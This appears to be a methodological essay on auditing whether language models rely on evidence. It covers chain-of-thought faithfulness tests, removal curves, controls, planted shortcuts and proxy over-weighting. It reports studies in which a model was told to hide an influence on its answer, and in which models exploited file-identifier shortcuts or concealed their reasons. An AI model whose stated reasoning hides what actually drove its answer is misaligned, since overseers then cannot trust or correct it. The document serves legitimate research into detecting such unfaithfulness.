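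Tests of the same property can also disagree. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appealed to a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was poor at recognising when reasoning mentioned a hint. They therefore repeated their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

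Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared behavioural tests of faithfulness with human labels. When the model's answer was right, the tests distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning modestly well, scoring 0.63 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the answer was wrong, they did no better than chance, and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. Jia and Mu, like Ye and colleagues, kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, so their results don't cover wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained models to do better on one faithfulness test and checked whether they improved on others. It concludes that researchers should use the tests together, because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness.

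### Depending on a step, and on its reason

All these tests can show that an answer depends on a step without showing that it does so for the reason given. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) separates behavioural dependence (which earlier steps affect what the model writes next) from semantic dependence (which earlier steps justify it).

Take an invented chain of thought about a patient:

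1. The X-ray shows a shadow on one lung.
2. The patient is 80 years old.
3. A shadow like this indicates pneumonia.

The model then answers "pneumonia". Its written argument uses steps 1 and 3 but not the age in step 2. If changing the age to 20 changes the answer, the model relies on step 2, and a test that altered this step would record that reliance. But a reader couldn't see the reliance in the written argument, and so would misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

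To measure this, Liu and colleagues have a language model identify the smallest set of earlier steps that justifies each later step and the answer. If *q* is the question, *Y* the answer, *S* the steps that justify it and *R* the remaining steps, then

unfaithfulness of the answer = *I*(*Y*; *R* | *q*, *S*) / [ *I*(*Y*; *R* | *q*, *S*) + *I*(*Y*; *S* | *q*) ].

The numerator is the information that the unrelated steps add to the supporting ones, and the denominator is all the information the answer draws from earlier steps. They calculate a version of this ratio for each chain of thought, and a similar score for all the steps together.

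To test the scores, researchers told Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. The answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions requiring facts from several sources. When they instead gave the model a hidden outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on the questions requiring several facts. These increases are small but in the expected direction. They may not come entirely from greater dependence on unrelated steps, because a model that already has the answer may need the supporting steps less, which also raises the ratio.

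The scores depend on how well the language model identifies the supporting steps, and they can't show how the answer uses those steps. If the model copies the word "pneumonia" from step 3, its dependence on that step still counts as faithful. An auditor could test for this by rewriting step 1 to describe clear lungs and leaving step 3 unchanged. A model that uses the stated reason should then withdraw the diagnosis or point out the contradiction, while one that copies the conclusion will still answer "pneumonia".

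## What must an audit add before a falling curve shows reliance?

A falling curve has at least two explanations. The model may have relied on the evidence, or something else about the removal may have lowered the response. The curve supports reliance only as far as it is more likely with reliance than without it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of reliance after the test = odds before × P(result | reliance) / P(result | no reliance).

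Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve falls steadily for 90% of models that rely on the evidence. It also falls for 60% of models that don't, because gaps and broken sentences often lower confidence anyway. For an auditor who starts at even odds, a falling curve multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), which raises the probability of reliance only from 50% to 60%.

The auditor then runs a matched control and finds that removing the evidence lowers the response clearly more than removing irrelevant text does. If 80% of models that rely on the evidence pass this test, and 10% of those that don't, the odds of reliance rise a further eight times to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. The control result raises the odds much more than the curve did because fewer rival explanations predict it.

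Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the tests are independent, both among models that rely on the evidence and among those that don't, and they probably aren't. A model can pass the control only if removing the evidence lowers its response, so almost any model that passes will also have a falling curve. If every model that passes has one, the probability of both results is 0.8 with reliance and 0.1 without. The curve then adds no information beyond the control, and the probability of reliance is 89%.

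That error is small, but it grows when several tests share a weakness. Suppose the evidence passage introduces terms that later sentences need, and none of the control passages do. Passing three controls would seem to multiply the odds by 512 (8 × 8 × 8), although the second and third add almost nothing. A different kind of test, such as reversing the claim in the evidence passage, would add more.

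The probability that a model relies on its evidence also depends on how common such reliance is among similar models. If one in ten relies on its evidence, both results together raise the probability to only 57%, even if the tests are independent.

### What several doses add to two

The simplest removal test compares the response with all the evidence and with none. In this invented example, three models give the same result on that comparison, a fall of 0.45:

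| Share of evidence removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Model A loses almost all its confidence at the first cut. It must have relied on something in that quarter of the text, unless the cut itself disturbed the model. Its confidence then has little room left to fall, so we learn nothing more from the later cuts.

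Model B shows a threshold. Its confidence holds until the last quarter is deleted, either because only that quarter contains the decisive fact or because every quarter repeats it. The auditor can tell which by deleting the quarters in a different order. If only one quarter contains the fact, confidence will drop when that quarter is deleted, whereas if every quarter repeats it, confidence will still hold until the last deletion.

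Model C may lose a little support with each deletion, or it may be reacting to gaps that grow with the dose. Testing more doses would not separate these explanations, just as it would not expose the confounders that Shimonovich and colleagues warn about in epidemiology.

Extra doses help most when the auditor predicts the curve's shape beforehand. Höfler notes that some epidemiologists look for whatever shape a theory predicts, even if it is curved or changes direction. An auditor who deletes a text from start to finish could put the decisive sentence in the third quarter and predict a sharp drop at 75%, then move it to the first quarter and predict a sharp drop at 25%. An artefact that grows smoothly with the number of deleted words would produce neither drop.

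### Fixing the claim, the units and the response

An audit should start with a precise claim about what the model relies on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show why in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether an immune receptor binds to a peptide, a short piece of protein. The model received results from five protein-analysis tools. On new peptides it scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, and a model without the tool results scored 0.49, so the first model seemed to be using the biological evidence.

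One tool's output contained a file name with a database identifier, and the identifiers correlated with the right answers. When Liu and colleagues replaced every identifier with a placeholder, the score fell to 0.50. When they replaced the peptide sequences instead, it stayed at 0.82. The model depended on the tool results, but apparently on the identifiers rather than the biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholders may also have removed related signals or made the input unfamiliar, though the peptide test makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

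Treating identifiers and sequences as separate units exposed the shortcut. If all five tool results had been treated as one piece of evidence, the test would have supported the wrong conclusion.

The auditor must also decide what counts as relying on a unit. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats a piece of information as influential only if removing it changes the answer, so information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence. This definition of dependence is reasonable, but it would miss reliance on redundant evidence.

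Shanklin and colleagues list three choices behind any score of this kind: which inputs to compare, which change in the response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. An auditor should make all three before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could easily report the average or the share of questions affected, whichever looks better.

An audit also needs to choose its response measure carefully. In the drug-trial study by Brilli and Georgila, accuracy varied by 63 percentage points across ten versions of the prompt, while average stated confidence varied by only 12. When the prompt gave a false identity, the model was right 20% of the time, but its stated confidence was 71%. An auditor who recorded only stated confidence would have missed most of the effect.

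### Setting doses by information

Doses based on length can mislead because texts of the same length may contain very different amounts of information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, which found that extra copies of a record can sway a model, includes a design that separates length from information. The researchers started with prompts containing three records about a claim. They made one longer version by adding three copies of one of those records, and another by adding three different records supporting the same side. Both versions contained six records, but the copies added no information. Deleting the three copies would show how much of a fall in the curve comes from the number of records alone.

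The opposite design changes the information but keeps the length fixed. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of rankings in AI search, withdrew the records that supported claims in candidate texts in five steps, from none of the 1,050 records to all of them, without editing the texts. Texts rich in supported claims did steadily worse, while four comparison groups stayed flat. The decline was expected because the scoring depended on whether claims had support, but neither length nor format can explain it.

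For ordinary prompts, the auditor can replace relevant sentences with irrelevant ones of equal length. The auditor should also try at least one other removal method, run matched controls at every dose, and delete all statements of a repeated fact together.

### Analysing single cases

The auditor should then calculate a result for each question before averaging. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this with 30 series of sales data. It measures the gap between the ranked-removal and random-removal curves for each series, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. Each series counts once, however many doses it has. Treating 100 questions at five doses as 500 independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

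Comparing each question with itself also makes the test more precise. When Brilli and Georgila compared accuracy with and without the dossier, pairing answers from the same case reduced the standard error from about 0.031 to between 0.013 and 0.017.

Auditors who find a flat curve should also report the smallest effect they could have detected. On 96 biology questions with the full passage, Brilli and Georgila found that replacing names with codes changed no answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but they could rule out only effects larger than 3.1 percentage points.

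### Testing the trend

Requiring that no curve ever rises is too strict. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) measured how strongly repetition primed small language models. The response rose with the dose in all nine combinations of model size and training length, and every trend was statistically significant. But in one combination, only 12 of the 25 individual curves moved in one direction throughout.

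Isotonic regression handles small violations by finding the closest curve that never rises. If *y*ₖ is the measured response at dose *k*, it chooses values *m*ₖ that minimise

Σ (*y*ₖ − *m*ₖ)², subject to *m*₁ ≥ *m*₂ ≥ … ≥ *m*ₙ.

For the invented responses 0.95, 0.88, 0.91, 0.70 and 0.55, isotonic regression replaces the second and third with their average, giving 0.95, 0.895, 0.895, 0.70 and 0.55. This curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation. But isotonic curves are flexible enough to fit random numbers fairly well, so the auditor needs a comparison. For example, the auditor can shuffle the dose labels within each question many times and count how often an isotonic curve fits the shuffled data as well as it fits the real data.

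Page's trend test is simpler, and it suits audits that ask the same questions at every dose. The auditor ranks each question's responses from highest (1) to lowest and calculates

*L* = Σ *k* × *R*ₖ,

where *R*ₖ is the sum of the ranks at dose *k* over all questions. With five doses, a question contributes 55 if its response falls at every step and 45 on average if the dose makes no difference. The example above contributes 54, because only one neighbouring pair is out of order.

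Both tests show whether the response tends to fall, but an artefact that grows with the dose would pass them easily. It is much more informative to apply them to the difference between the control curve and the evidence curve:

*D*ₖ = response after removing control text − response after removing evidence.

If the evidence matters beyond the disruption, *D*ₖ should rise with the dose. Brilli and Georgila tested for a trend in a similar difference, the accuracy lost when names are hidden. They estimated a slope for each question and found that blacking out the whole passage increased this loss by about 15 percentage points (*p* = 0.004).

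Trend tests based on ranks don't measure the size of the change. A fall from 0.950 to 0.946 in four equal steps gets a perfect score, so the auditor should also report how far the response fell. Averages over repeated runs can also hide failures. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) adjusted internal signals at ten strengths and required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between strength and response. With one method on one task, only three of eight runs passed. The mean correlation was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.60, which implies that the response tended to move the wrong way in at least one run.

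### Checking the audit against known answers

When a removal test finds no effect, either the model didn't rely on the evidence or the test couldn't detect that it did. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this by taking sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deleting that word. The difference between the two versions is known and redundancy can't hide its effect, so a working test should detect the change in sentiment.

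Such a check is called a positive control, and it shows only whether the test can detect reliance on the kind of evidence the check contains. Brilli and Georgila added a line to the dossier that agreed with the correct outcome 95% of the time, and the model's accuracy rose to 0.962. When the line was unrelated to the outcome, accuracy was 0.479, because the model followed the line almost every time. Their set-up could clearly detect reliance on one decisive line, but it might still have missed reliance on many weak clues spread across a dossier.

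A stronger check is to plant a dependence in a model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial examples to sets of film reviews and online comments. In these examples, certain words determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. In some versions one word was enough, while in others a word counted only if a second one was present, or the order of two words decided the label.

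The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% on new artificial examples, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict those labels, so the special words should have ranked highest in importance.

In BERT, 98% to 100% of LIME's top-ranked words were the planted ones when the shortcut was a single word, compared with 59% to 88% for two-word shortcuts. A likely reason is that LIME gives each word its own weight, whereas the effect of one planted word depended on the other. LIME's score also depended on which token replaced the removed words. On short reviews with a shortcut that needed two words together, it was 88% with the token for unknown words and 62% with BERT's mask token, which had not appeared in the models' training data for the task.

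A simple gradient score found at least 87% of the planted words in BERT, but on most of the datasets it found only about half of them in an older recurrent network. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method on the type of model and shortcut the auditor is concerned about.

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that the model uses all of it. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network learned to recognise planted squares with 100% accuracy by using only their corners. If a removal test had shown that the centre was unimportant to the network, the result would have been correct, even though the centre was part of the planted signal. The reverse happens in the toy dataset of Hooker and colleagues, where the best model uses features that contain no signal of their own.

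Researchers can also plant a reason for an answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) changed what models treated as true, mostly by adding false facts to the prompt. One question was how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a model that treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, but for a different reason. An explanation that is right for one model is therefore wrong for the other, and a good test should score the right explanation higher for each model.

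Early answering identified the right explanation 75% of the time for Qwen 2.5 on simple factual questions, but only 42% of the time for Gemma 2. On three other tasks it scored between 29% and 50%, where chance is 50%. These results may be partly due to the planted facts, which seem to have failed on one of the tasks. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that performance varies by task and model, and that replacing the reasoning with dots worked best overall.

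They also found that early answering scored 75% on Qwen's factual questions when they recorded probabilities, but only 3% when they recorded just whether the answer changed. The 3% mostly reflects ties, which count as failures. Cutting either explanation usually left the answer unchanged, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

Human judgement is a weaker standard, because people can't see how a model reached its answer. On algebra problems in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), early answering agreed only weakly with faithfulness labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.05 to 0.34 across four models.

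An auditor can also use known-answer tests to estimate the probabilities in the likelihood calculation. The auditor could run the same removal test on models with and without a planted dependence, and count how often each group passes. The estimates would be useful only if the planted dependence resembled the one under audit.

### How much reliance does the evidence warrant?

A model can rely on information that deserves little weight. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, built a task in which they could calculate how much weight the information deserved. Each prompt described two simulated patients with numeric fields, and the model chose which patient should have priority. Some fields always predicted risk, while others, the proxies, differed between two hidden groups and predicted risk only when the researchers set them to.

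The researchers replaced one patient's proxy values with the values that patient would have had in the other group. They defined reliance as

reliance = P(choose the patient | values for one group) − P(choose the patient | values for the other),

averaged over pairs of patients and both orders of presentation. They then made the same replacements for two reference decision-makers. One knew the exact rule for risk. The other was a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 labelled examples that the language model saw.

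In the main comparison, when the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them was zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance was about 21 percentage points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 24, Qwen3.7-max's 25 and GPT-5.6 Terra's 29. The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For each point that the regression's reliance rose, the average reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by only 0.05 points. In a repeated measurement, GPT-5.6 Terra's rose by 0.28 points.

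DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless and 21 points when the regression supported 23. An auditor who measured only the change in its choices would have seen nearly the same result both times, although the reliance was almost entirely unjustified in the first case and about right in the second.

Part of the problem was how the prompt displayed the values. With worthless proxies, Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points when the labels ran from level 1 to level 4, and −1.5 when arbitrary letter codes carried the same information. GPT and Qwen also relied more on the ordered labels than on the letter codes. The models may have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need.

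These differences didn't show up in accuracy. In one condition, the models' reliance differed by 16.7 points but their accuracy by only about two. Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records and found that swapping the insurer and source of admission changed its choices by only 0.2 points. As a positive control, they changed a patient's insurer to Medicaid under a rule that justified a shift of 10.4 points, and the choices shifted by 40.3. The small effect of the swap therefore didn't mean that Sonnet was unable to use such fields, although the control also involved a larger change.

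The regression had an advantage because it was set up to treat risk as a weighted sum and was given the noise level of the examples. Wu and Xiao describe it as one explicit standard rather than the only correct one. This advantage could explain why the language models adjusted less, but it doesn't justify giving 20 points or more of influence to fields that predict nothing.

### The strongest conclusion from each result

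| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The response falls steadily, with no control | Removing the material affects the output |
| Removing evidence and removing control text lower the response equally | The audit found no effect of the evidence beyond disruption, but hasn't ruled out reliance |
| Removing evidence lowers the response more than several matched controls do, with more than one removal operator | The output probably depends on something in the evidence |
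| The same, and the answer follows the evidence when the auditor reverses it | The model relies on the evidence's content for these questions |
| The response holds when one copy of a fact goes, then drops more than with a matched control when all copies go | The answer depends on having at least one copy, but the copy it used is unknown |
| The response stays flat, and a comparable positive control works | The model can answer without the evidence, to within the smallest effect the audit could detect |
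| The response stays flat, with no positive control | None about reliance |
| The average falls, but single curves differ | Removal affects some answers, which the auditor must identify one by one |
| Accuracy rises as evidence goes | Removal helps the model, which may still have relied on the evidence |
| Stated confidence falls, but the answer and its probability don't | Removal affects the model's report of its confidence, with no sign of an effect on the answer |
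| The answer follows changes in the evidence by more than an explicit reference supports | The model relies on the evidence more than that reference warrants |
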